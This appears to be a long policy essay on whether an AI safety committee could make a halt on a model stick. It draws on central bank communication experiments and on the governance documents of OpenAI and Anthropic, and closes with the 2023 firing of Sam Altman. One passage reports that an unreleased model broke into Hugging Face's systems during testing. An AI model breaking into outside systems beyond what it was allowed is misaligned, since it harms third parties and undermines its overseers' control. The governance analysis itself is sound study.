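Traders study everything the Fed publishes because they can lose money by missing something, but most people who pay more for a mortgage after a rate rise never see the Fed's reasons. Researchers test whether an explanation would change these people's minds by showing different messages to groups chosen at random. If the groups are large enough, any clear difference in their later answers should come from the messages.

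An explanation can affect understanding, trust and acceptance differently. Suppose the Bank of England raises rates and a homeowner's mortgage goes up by £200 a month. She may understand why the Bank did it and expect lower inflation. She may trust the Bank, meaning that she thinks it is competent and cares about people like her. Or she may accept the decision, meaning that she won't try to get it reversed even though it hurts her. She could understand the decision and still vote for a party that promises to take control of interest rates.

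Central banks often say they need trust. The Bank of England's code of conduct, for example, says the Bank's ability to achieve its mission "depends on public trust" (quoted in Ehrmann, 2024). But experimenters have found trust harder to measure than what people understand and expect.

### A number, a statement and a newspaper article

Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber (2019) compared a wide range of messages in *Monetary Policy Communications and Their Effects on Household Inflation Expectations*. In May and June 2018 they surveyed nearly 20,000 Americans from a panel whose members scan their shopping for a market research firm. Fewer than 20% knew that the Fed was aiming for 2% inflation, and almost 40% thought its target was 10% or more.

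The researchers asked people what inflation they expected over the next year, gave eight groups different information and a ninth group none, and then asked again. The table shows how many percentage points each message changed expected inflation by, compared with the ninth group.

| Information | Immediate change | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Current inflation (2.3%) | −1.0 to −1.1 | No reduction left |
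| The Fed's target (2%) | −1.0 to −1.1 | About a quarter left |
| The Fed's forecast (1.9%) | −1.0 to −1.1 | About a quarter left |
| The Fed's full statement | −1.2 | No clear effect |
| A *USA Today* article on the same meeting | −0.5 | About half left |
| The unemployment rate | −0.3 | Slight effect left |
| A recent rise in petrol prices | +1.4 to +1.5 | Slightly below the ninth group |
| US population growth (2% over three years) | −0.2 to −0.3 | No effect |

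The effects had worn off within six months, by which time people who had learned the Fed's target had mostly forgotten it. Population growth has almost nothing to do with inflation, so the small effect in the last row suggests that some people moved their answers towards whatever number they had just read.

The Fed's long, dense statement changed expectations hardly more than a single figure did, so the Fed's reasons seem to have added little for this purpose. The news about petrol had a larger effect than anything from the Fed, though petrol is only about 5% of an average household's spending.

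Coibion and colleagues think the newspaper article had a weak effect because readers discounted it for coming from a newspaper. In a later survey of more than 28,000 people from the panel, respondents rated newspapers less credible on the economy than television, the government or friends, and rated social media highest. The researchers could not test this explanation directly by presenting the Fed's own statement as a newspaper article, because they could only use truthful messages.

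The content of the articles also mattered. People surveyed in June read that inflation was "creeping higher", and they lowered their expectations only about half as much as those who had read a calmer article in May. After three months, reading an article and being told only the target still lowered expectations by about the same amount, roughly a quarter of a point.

Messages about the distant future may have no effect on most people. In *Forward Guidance and Household Expectations*, Coibion, Georgarakos and colleagues tested 22 messages on more than 25,000 members of the same panel. Information about interest rates this year and next had a strong effect, but forecasts further ahead had no additional effect.

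### Simpler words

In November 2017 the Bank of England began publishing a plain-English summary of its quarterly *Inflation Report*, with icons and charts, alongside the traditional summary. Andrew Haldane, then the Bank's chief economist, and the economist Michael McMahon tested the new version on 285 members of the public and a group of economics graduate students at Oxford. Both groups found it easier to understand than the traditional one, according to *Central Bank Communications and the General Public* (2018). It brought the public's view of the economy closer to the Bank's but did not clearly change the students' view. Only the students came away with a better opinion of the Bank.

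The samples were small, and people often overestimate how much they have understood. Bholat, Broughton and colleagues (2018), in *Enhancing central bank communications with behavioural insights*, therefore tested 2,275 people chosen to resemble the British population. Each person read one of four summaries of the same report, answered five factual questions about it, and had to work out what a friend who spends £100 a week on groceries should budget for next year.

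| Summary | Words | Average score out of 5 | Correct on groceries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 879 | 2.0 | 27% |
| Plain English | 1,069 | 2.5 | 30% |
| Plain English, shortened | 535 | 2.6 | 35% |
| "Relatable" | 407 | 2.9 | 58% |

The "relatable" version used "you" for the reader and "rising prices" instead of "inflation", and explained the interest-rate decision in terms of prices, pay and jobs. It also showed what 2% inflation does to the price of a £100 basket of goods, which was good preparation for the grocery question. Even so, its readers got only slightly more than half of the factual questions right.

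Trust changed much less than understanding. Only the relatable version made people trust the information more, though not by much. That version also improved their opinion of the Bank by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, compared with the traditional summary. When asked to explain their answers, some people with little trust mentioned a general distrust of the financial system, which clearer writing about inflation is unlikely to reduce.

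About 22% of people given the traditional summary gave up before the end, compared with 14% of those given the relatable one. If those who gave up were mostly people who found the text difficult, the true gap in understanding is larger than the table shows. But Bholat and colleagues tested readers on separate facts, and did not check whether they understood how those facts led to the interest-rate decision or whether they agreed with it.

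### Explaining what a target is for

In July 2021 the European Central Bank (ECB) replaced its aim of inflation "below but close to" 2% with a symmetric 2% target, which treats inflation that stays below target as just as bad as inflation that stays above it. Two months later, three of its economists used a survey of more than 10,000 people in six countries to test ways of explaining the change (Ehrmann, Georgarakos and Kenny, 2023, *Credibility Gains from Communicating with the Public*). They asked how likely people thought it was that the ECB would keep prices stable over the next three years. This question measures the bank's credibility, which differs from trust in its intentions, because someone may trust the bank to try its best and still doubt that it will succeed.

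People who received no information put the chance at 43% on average. A description of the new target raised this by about 2 percentage points. Another group, which also read an explanation of the target's purpose, gave answers a further 2.7 points higher. The explanation was that a 2% target leaves room to support the economy with low interest rates in bad times, and that inflation might then go moderately above 2% for a while. Other groups read about the ECB's plans on climate change or housing costs, topics people had often raised at its public consultations, but these additions made no difference.

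The effect of the target alone had disappeared after three months. About half of the gain from the fuller explanation remained after three months and after six, although the six-month estimate is less certain. Over the same period, inflation in the euro area rose from 3.4% to 7.4%. The fuller explanation's effect may have lasted because readers had been told about a period above target, so the rise may have looked less like a broken promise.

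The explanation was also the only message that clearly helped people who knew little about finance; hearing the target without its purpose had little effect on them. If an AI safety committee announced only that a model had failed a threshold, the announcement might likewise have little effect on people who didn't know what the threshold was meant to prevent.

These gains are modest. Even with the best explanation, people on average still thought the ECB was slightly more likely to fail than to succeed.

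### Who delivers the message

In *Diverse Policy Committees Can Reach Underrepresented Groups*, D'Acunto, Fuster and Weber (2021) surveyed 9,140 Americans in August and September 2020, varying which policymaker was pictured beside the same message. Most participants read the Fed's forecasts for unemployment or inflation next to a photograph of one of three policymakers: Thomas Barkin, a white man; Raphael Bostic, a black man; or Mary Daly, a white woman. A comparison group saw neither a forecast nor a policymaker.

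Among white women who saw the unemployment forecast with Barkin's picture, 48% gave expectations that matched it. The share was 52–56% with Bostic's or Daly's picture, and 32% among those who saw no forecast. The choice of picture had a larger effect on black women, but it made little difference to people's expectations about inflation.

Seeing Bostic or Daly also lowered distrust of the Fed among white women and black respondents, by about 10–20% of its average level. White men's trust did not change significantly. Hispanic men, whose ethnic group had nobody on the committee, became more likely to distrust the Fed's ability to manage the economy.

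In a follow-up survey some weeks later, 2,933 of the participants chose between an article quoting a Fed official and one quoting an official from the Congressional Budget Office. Women were 13 percentage points more likely to pick the Fed article when the Fed official was a woman.

D'Acunto and colleagues used only one photograph for each type of policymaker, so some of the effect may come from how those three people look. Still, the results suggest that a committee's membership affects who listens to it and believes it. Engineers might react similarly if they saw that nobody on a safety committee had built a model, but this is a guess, because the researchers varied race and sex but not professional background.

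### Getting people's attention

Participants in an experiment read the message because somebody pays or asks them to, but outside experiments most people never see it. When Ehrmann and his colleagues asked consumers in September 2021 what they had heard about the ECB over the summer, more than half said nothing, and only about 10% had heard about its new strategy, despite wide press coverage. When the Fed changed its strategy in 2020, Coibion, Gorodnichenko and colleagues, in *Average Inflation Targeting and Household Expectations*, found a very small rise in the share of Americans who had heard news about monetary policy, and it faded within days. Those who had heard the news were no better than anyone else at identifying the new strategy.

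Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Fed, predicted in 2018 that central banks would keep trying to reach the public but that "for the most part, they will fail". He was slightly more hopeful in *Central Bank Communication with the General Public*, a 2024 review of the research written with Ehrmann and colleagues. They see some promise in these efforts but stress that people know little about central banks and have little desire to learn more.

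In *What happens when central banks communicate with non-experts*, Jung and Mongelli think they have answered doubts about explaining monetary policy to the public. Between December 2022 and May 2025, they ran an experiment with about 5,000 visitors to the ECB's headquarters. Some groups heard an hour-long talk about monetary policy, while others heard about the ECB's other work or answered the survey questions before their talk. The monetary policy talk moved the inflation expectations of about 15% of its listeners closer to the ECB's target. This share was 42% among people who had known nothing about the subject, but the expectations of those who already knew a lot did not change significantly.

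This is good evidence that a patient explanation works on people who listen to all of it. But the participants had chosen to visit a central bank, and no bank can give an hour-long talk to everyone in the euro area. The ECB's talk also had a larger effect on German speakers who heard it in their own language. Jung and Mongelli attribute this to trust, although these listeners may have understood more.

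Inattention is probably less of a problem for a body that affects a small, identifiable group. A company can gather its engineers in a room, and they will want to know why their project has stopped.

### Publishing reasons or opening the process

Political scientists have tested how transparency affects legitimacy. They distinguish between publishing reasons, where a body decides in private and explains itself afterwards, and opening the process, where outsiders can watch it decide. *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues, 2014) compared the two by giving people different written accounts of how representatives had made a decision in a school.

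Openness could make people more willing to accept the procedure, but the representatives could also gain legitimacy by deciding behind closed doors and carefully justifying the decision afterwards. An open process did better only when the discussion people saw came close to an ideal of reasoned debate.

Real committees often fall short of that ideal, and the Fed's transcripts suggest that being watched can make their debates worse. This strengthens the case for a safety committee to publish its reasons but keep its early discussions private.

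Openness may help less when the decision makes people uncomfortable, and many people dislike seeing anyone put a price on a life, however carefully they do it. In *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* (2014), de Fine Licht found that openness did less for perceived legitimacy when decision-makers had to weigh human life or well-being against money.

This is likely to cause an AI guardian more trouble when it approves a model than when it halts one. When it halts a model, it gives up revenue to prevent deaths, which is the trade-off most people prefer. If it approves a model for its large commercial benefits despite a small chance that it will cause mass deaths, its published reasons may cause outrage even if they are sound. Halting a model can also lead to deaths, for example by delaying medical research, and a candid explanation would have to admit that.

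Openness has an even weaker record of increasing trust. *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues, 2013) reports experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea. The effects were small and sometimes negative, and the negative effect was stronger in South Korea. Trust may fall because people who learn more about how a government works discover things they don't like.

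The least encouraging results concern whether people accept decisions. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2019) used a large number of experiments to compare the effects of a fair procedure and of getting the result one wanted. Fair treatment helped, but the result mattered far more. If that holds for companies, even a very fair procedure will leave many people unwilling to accept a halt that greatly harms their interests.

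### What a halted model would need

Different groups can undermine a halt in different ways, so a safety committee would need different things from each. It would most need managers and engineers to accept the halt, because they must leave the model switched off. They don't have to like the committee, and many may think it is wrong, but they need to understand the order well enough to carry it out, including whether it covers use inside the company.

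Investors' expectations matter more than their trust. If they believe the halt will last, they have less reason to spend time and money trying to reverse it. The committee's stated reasons could help by showing which test results would end the halt, but investors would also look at whether anyone can overrule the committee.

The committee would need some trust from the wider public, mainly because legislators and state attorneys general may have to decide whether to defend it. The experiments suggest that it should explain the danger in everyday terms and say what its safety limit is for. They also suggest that a single announcement won't be enough, because most of the measured effects faded within three to six months, about as long as a serious halt might last. If halts lapsed unless the committee renewed them, it would also have regular occasions to explain itself again.

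All this evidence comes from people with much less at stake than an AI company's staff. The homeowner with the higher mortgage payment comes closest, but the central bank experiments included no question about whether people like her would try to reverse the decision. An engineer whose shares might lose half their value has a stronger motive to resist and knows enough to find weaknesses in the committee's argument. OpenAI's board published only a short statement when it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, so we cannot tell from that case whether a fuller explanation would have kept the staff from threatening to leave.

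A company could run a closer test before it needed to halt a model, by describing an imaginary halt to its employees and telling them how much money each of them would lose. Some, chosen at random, would see only the order, while others would also see the committee's reasons or a record of its debate. The company could then ask whether they would comply, sign a petition against the halt or look for another job. People may behave differently when the money is real, so the answers would probably understate the resistance to a real halt. If most employees said they would resist even with no real money at stake, the committee would know that better explanations were not enough to protect its decision.

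## What the founding documents of OpenAI and Anthropic allow

A safety committee needs the right to give an order, however good its reasons are. At OpenAI and Anthropic, that right comes from charters, special shares, private contracts and, in OpenAI's case, promises to two state attorneys general. Both companies have kept some of the most important terms private.

### How the OpenAI Foundation controls the company

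On October 28, 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit above it became the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the Foundation's stake at 26% and Microsoft's at about 27%, with current and former employees and other investors holding the rest.

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors, rather than through its 26% stake. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or, with some exceptions, create new shares that vote on directors.

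The Foundation can remove directors too, but it shares that power with investors. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed OpenAI's original plan, points out that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove directors. Other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share has one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, about 90% of the other shares would have to be voted for it. If new share issues diluted the Foundation's stake to 15%, that figure would fall to about 78%. Investors could not choose the replacement, but a director who knows they can remove her may be more reluctant to upset them.

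The memorandum also lets the Foundation give up its Class N shares if its own board decides to. Before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, or to lose its sole right to appoint directors, it must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice. The attorney general can use that time to hire experts at the Foundation's expense and prepare a court case, but the memorandum gives him no veto. In Lohmann's model, this notice requirement raises the override cost but does not prevent an override.

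The role of Delaware's attorney general partly answers the complaint that mission guardians have no principal. Under Delaware law she represents the beneficiaries of a non-profit, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Most of those people cannot vote for her, but she can go to court if the Foundation's directors neglect the mission.

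### The committee's power over a release

The Safety and Security Committee only made recommendations when OpenAI's board formed it in May 2024. Its members were the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman (OpenAI, 2024). A board resolution that September set out its present authority, and the 2025 memorandum confirmed that the committee can halt a release even when the company's own thresholds would permit it. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee.

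The memorandum also requires the company's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not stockholders' financial interests. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation have to balance the two. If investors complain that a halt destroyed the value of their shares, an OpenAI director can reply that the law forbade her to take this into account. The rule does not clearly extend to other decisions where money and mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

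It is less clear whether the company needs the committee's permission or only has to stop if told to. The memorandum provides for a contract that will give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. If that right covers every release, the company cannot release a model until the committee approves it. A power to halt would let the company release a model unless the committee acted in time, which is much weaker than an approval right if managers control the evidence.

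OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) fits the weaker interpretation because it leaves the final decision on a release to the chief executive. The Safety Advisory Group cannot delay him by withholding its advice. The Safety and Security Committee can review his decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse them. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) overstates the committee's power, crediting it with final authority over releases.

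The documents are compatible if the chief executive ordinarily decides and the committee can stop him. Where they conflict, the memorandum should prevail, because it is later and binds OpenAI to a state government, while the framework is a policy the company can rewrite. In May 2026, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. Not For Private Gain (2026) also quotes him as saying that requests for more data "prior to final review" had caused other delays. So the committee does seem to review models before release, though this testimony describes requests rather than orders.

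The committee's freedom to go beyond the company's thresholds matters because management can lower its own requirements. If a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, the framework allows OpenAI to relax its own. OpenAI must judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. The committee can refuse such a change, which it could not do if it were confined to enforcing the framework.

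In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) gives two reasons: a coming model, Astra, might have reached the critical threshold for cyberattack capability, and another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A power to halt releases does little to stop a model that does harm during testing. But the committee's remit covers development as well as deployment, so its approval right may extend to training and internal tests. That depends on how the contract, which OpenAI has not published, defines "safety and security". It is also not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier security failures that led to the break-in.

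OpenAI has a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026, which largely covers models released outside the company. Not For Private Gain calls it a weaker version of the older framework. But OpenAI faces penalties under California law if it breaks the newer framework, so the state can punish breaches of it more easily than breaches of the older one, which promises more.

### Who serves on OpenAI's committee, and what they can find out

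The Foundation had eight directors at the time of the restructuring, and all but Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI said the overlap would avoid fragmented governance. In July 2026 it added David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, to both boards. When the Foundation considers whether to replace the company's directors, most of its own directors are therefore considering whether to keep themselves on the company's board.

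Kolter attends the company's board and committee meetings as an observer without a vote, and he receives the information the board regularly gets. This protects him from being left out of a discussion, but it doesn't help if the board itself receives a report late or incomplete.

The attorneys general also required the Foundation to have, within a year, a second director who does not sit on the company's board. In September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training language models on human feedback. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. His appointment clearly satisfies Delaware's condition. California's condition refers to a "current" Foundation director, which could mean someone already serving in 2025, but a new director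 with no seat on the company's board serves the same purpose at least as well.

Christiano joined the safety committee too. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that he was not endorsing OpenAI's practices by joining, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour they can verify. He also advises the US government's centre for evaluating AI models. The OpenAI Foundation says he will stay out of the centre's model evaluations and anything there that involves OpenAI.

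Two technically able members with no seat on the company's board add real independence, but both are part-time. The memorandum requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, technology and services it reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. Yet in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the non-profit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part that "ensures safety". If Taylor really sees their roles that way, the Foundation may never ask for the staff it is entitled to.

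The Foundation also gains when the company grows. Besides its 26% stake, it holds a warrant, which is a right to receive more shares if the company's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. That money would go to charity, not to the committee's members, but a cautious decision could still cost the Foundation billions of dollars that it would like to spend on medical research.

### Anthropic's five kinds of shares

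Anthropic's trust has no such stake. Its power comes from one of the five classes of common stock that the company described when it filed to go public in October 2026. Only one of the five was for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

- **Class A**, sold to the public, has one vote per share.
- **Class N**, held mainly by strategic business partners, has no vote except where the law requires one. (OpenAI's Class N shares, confusingly, are the ones that confer control.)
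- **Class T** belongs to the trust and lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors.
- **Class F** is a single share held by a company that the seven co-founders set up. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors.
- **Class E** goes to employees other than the founders, and has a vote only on certain limited matters.

Class T, F and E shares have no claim on the company's profits. If every public shareholder voted against the founders on an ordinary resolution, the founders would still win, by 50.1% to 49.9%. Selling more Class A shares does not change this (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). But if a majority of the remaining founders cannot agree, their share's votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders.

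The trust and the founders can therefore choose the whole board between them. Anthropic also counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempt such companies from the usual requirement that most directors be independent, so they provide little protection if the trust chooses badly.

The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a plan for the trust to elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and the trust's appointees became a majority of the board.

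### What the trust can block, and who can overrule it

Press reports have said that the trust can block major decisions, while the prospectus says the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Both are partly right. The trust chooses a majority of the board, and that majority can block almost anything, but the trustees cannot order anyone to do anything about a particular model.

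If managers plan to release a model next week and the trustees think it is dangerous, the trustees can advise against it and urge the directors they elected to oppose it. If those directors refuse, the trustees can replace them and hope the new ones vote differently. The 2023 charter entitled the trust to advance notice of certain key board actions, but managers might release a model without a board vote, in which case the trust might not receive notice.

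Any new directors would also have a weaker legal duty than OpenAI's directors have. Anthropic's directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its public purpose. They may stop a profitable model on safety grounds, but nothing obliges them to ignore what it would have earned. The trust's real strength is that, over several years, it can fill the board with people who take the mission seriously and choose a majority willing to replace the chief executive.

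Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The best-known recent appointees come from law and public policy. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and Ben Bernanke followed in July. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That may suit a group whose main job is to choose directors, but it would be a serious weakness if the trustees ever had to judge for themselves whether a test result was alarming. OpenAI's committee is much better equipped to do that.

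It is less clear who can override the trust. The 2023 design gave that power to a large enough majority of stockholders. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees now hold it together, and the trust will effectively run the company once enough founders have left.

If he is right, public shareholders cannot remove the trust by themselves, and the founders would need their staff's support to do it. This protects the trust from investors who want faster profits. The protection is weaker after an unpopular halt, because employees might lose much of their wealth and the board would have stopped the founders' own plan. Some employees joined Anthropic because of its stated mission and may refuse to help remove the trust, but nobody knows how many.

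### Beside the Fed and the Bank of England

The equivalent terms for a central bank are in public statutes. The table compares the two company bodies with the Fed and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee. Terms of Anthropic's trust that come from its 2023 design are marked.

| | OpenAI's safety committee | Anthropic's trust | Federal Reserve | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The Foundation's board, from its own directors | Existing trustees, consulting Anthropic | President and Senate choose the seven governors; five regional bank presidents also vote on rates | Government chooses eight of nine members; the governor picks the other after consulting the chancellor |
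| Term | None in the memorandum | One year (2023) | 14 years for governors, four as chair | Eight years for the governor, five for deputies, three for outside members |
| Removal | No protection in the memorandum | Fellow trustees vote on the next term (2023); other grounds undisclosed | By the president, "for cause" | By the Bank with the chancellor's consent, for long absence, bankruptcy, inability or unfitness |
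| Budget | Company must supply what the Foundation reasonably needs | Undisclosed | Own income, without an annual vote in Congress | Own income and a levy on banks |
| Information | Chair observes company board meetings and gets the board's papers | Advance notice of certain board actions (2023) | Own staff and access to the banks it supervises | Own staff and access to the banks it supervises |
| Override | Foundation can narrow its powers after notifying California | Founders and employees together, by Mowshowitz's reading | A new law | Temporary Treasury order in extreme economic circumstances |
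| Duty to publish reasons | None for halts; the company must report yearly on its mission | None disclosed | Yes, in an annual report to Congress | Yes, in minutes that include votes, and in quarterly reports |

The Treasury's power to override the Bank of England has the most precise limits. Under the Bank of England Act 1998, the Treasury must consult the governor and issue a formal order. The order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months in any case. A government that used this power would have to defend it publicly and win a vote. By contrast, the Foundation has to tell one state official before it changes the committee's authority, but does not have to tell the public.

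The Act also lets a Treasury representative attend and speak at the committee's meetings without a vote. OpenAI reverses this arrangement by having Kolter observe the company he oversees. The British government already chooses the committee's members and sets its inflation target, so it still has power if its observer misses a document. Kolter, however, depends on what he sees and hears to know when to use his power.

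Neither company has published a rule as strong as the "for cause" clause that has so far kept Lisa Cook on the Fed's board. If the OpenAI Foundation's board disliked the safety committee's decisions, it could presumably put other directors on the committee, although the attorneys general might object. Anthropic's trustees could lose their seats within a year if their fellow trustees wanted them gone. Their main protection is that management has no vote on their reappointment.

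### What the companies have not published

Anthropic's most important missing document is the trust agreement. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the company had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Investors now know more from the prospectus, but the agreement itself would settle whether anyone can dismiss a trustee during a term, whether the trustees can hire their own experts, and who can act if they neglect their job. The trust is supposed to resist pressure from the company and its stockholders, yet according to the legal analysis the essay quotes, the company can enforce the agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough.

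Keeping the agreement secret may do little harm while the trustees and founders are on good terms. In a dispute, each side would claim to be following a text that employees, reporters and legislators could not read. James Coyne's fight with the Canadian government lasted as long as it did partly because the law was vague about who was responsible. A private agreement could cause the same confusion even if its wording is clear.

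Similarly, neither the OpenAI committee's contract with the company nor the September 2024 resolution is public. But California's attorney general is entitled to a copy of the contract and any material amendment, so at least one outsider with legal power can check whether the committee has the authority OpenAI promised. No official seems to be in that position for Anthropic's trust.

The committee has no duty to explain its decisions, a gap that is easier to fix and may matter more in the long run. The public learned of the committee's two formal delays only because Musk sued OpenAI and a lawyer questioned Kolter under oath. The public still does not know which models were affected or why the committee asked for the delays. In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning when it releases a major model, but the committee does not have to explain why it halts one. If the committee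 later stops a model and investors call the decision arbitrary, it will have no published record of careful judgments to point to.

Since 1935, the Federal Reserve Act has required the Fed to record the votes and reasons behind each open-market decision and report them to Congress every year. The Fed still kept its current policy secret for decades, so such a rule does not force a body to reveal everything at once. The Bank of England Act allows the Bank's committee to delay announcing an intervention in financial markets if immediate publication would defeat the purpose. A company charter could include a similar exception, under which the safety body would announce a halt and its general reasons within days but withhold any detail that would help an attacker until the company had fixed the weakness.

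## Companies whose mission guardians acted against the business

In 2023, OpenAI's directors formally had more power than most central bankers do. They ran a non-profit that fully controlled the commercial business, chose their own successors, and could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote. Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion and owned 49% of the commercial arm but had no seat on the board. Fried and Reiter quote a notice advising investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". In November 2023 the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and within five days most of them had lost their seats.

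### Five days in November

Three departures that year had cut the board from nine members to six. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever were OpenAI insiders. The other three members were outsiders: Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the RAND Corporation; and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive.

Sutskever had been concerned about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In a sworn deposition in October 2025, he said he had been waiting for a board on which most directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam". The departures created that majority. At the outsiders' request, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Most of its evidence was screenshots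 from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He sent it only to the outsiders because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he heard about them.

At noon on Friday, November 17, the directors other than Brockman told Altman on a video call that they were dismissing him. In their public statement, they gave one reason, that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They made Murati interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the dismissal only minutes before everyone else. At a staff meeting that afternoon, Sutskever said the board had done its duty to the mission, but the directors added no details to their statement. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned that day.

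On Saturday OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff in a memo that the firing had nothing to do with safety, security, finances or wrongdoing, and blamed a breakdown in communication. Thrive Capital and other investors campaigned for Altman's return, and Microsoft privately pressed for it. Senior managers told the directors that the company would not survive without him. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the board could not have a duty to let the company die. A director replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". Sutskever later testified that Toner had said something to this effect.

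Her answer was a defensible reading of the mission. OpenAI's charter promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building human-level AI first. But the answer was a poor way to win over people whose jobs depended on the company. Sutskever also testified that the directors held a call that weekend with Anthropic's leaders about merging the two companies under Anthropic's leadership, but the idea quickly fell through.

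On Sunday, talks about Altman's return failed. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff that firing Altman had been "the only path" to defend the mission. Late that night Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group, along with any colleagues who joined them.

On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised every employee a job, and complained that the directors had never supplied written evidence for their accusation. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever publicly regretted his part in the firing. Shear, whom the board had chosen as interim chief executive, wrote that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement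 about safety.

Many of the signers also expected to receive a lot of money soon. Thrive was preparing to buy employees' shares at a price valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the firing put the sale in doubt. On Tuesday Microsoft's chief technology officer publicly promised to match the pay of anyone who moved to Microsoft.

Late that evening in California, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. D'Angelo kept his seat, the other directors who had voted to fire Altman left, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined the board. Microsoft soon gained the right to send an observer. As concessions to the departing directors, Altman agreed to an investigation and did not rejoin the board until March 2024. But he had also influenced who would oversee him. California Insider reports that at a 2026 trial a lawyer pressed Altman about his conditions for returning, which included vetting a new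 board with the approval of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

### Why the directors fired Altman

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, but OpenAI published only a summary of their findings, in March 2024. The lawyers concluded that the previous board fired Altman because of a loss of trust between them, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They found that the board had acted within its authority, although Altman's conduct had not required his removal. They also found that the board had acted hastily, without conducting a full inquiry, giving Altman a chance to respond or notifying the people most affected in advance, and that it had not expected to destabilise the company.

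Toner and McCauley gave a different account in *The Economist* that May, writing that Altman's behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of important decisions and internal safety procedures. Toner added on a podcast that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about those procedures. These accounts partly fit WilmerHale's finding. Part-time directors without their own experts have to judge safety largely from what the chief executive tells them, so they can no longer do this if they stop believing him. This is a reason to replace a chief executive or hire independent experts, but it does not show that any particular model was dangerous.

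More evidence came from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. Toner testified in May 2026 that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from social media (Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026)). In recorded testimony, Murati described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026)). Altman testified that he had not tried to deceive the board. The judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims (KTVU's *Live updates*). Because those claims were about OpenAI's turn towards profit, the verdict did not decide whether Altman had deserved to lose his job.

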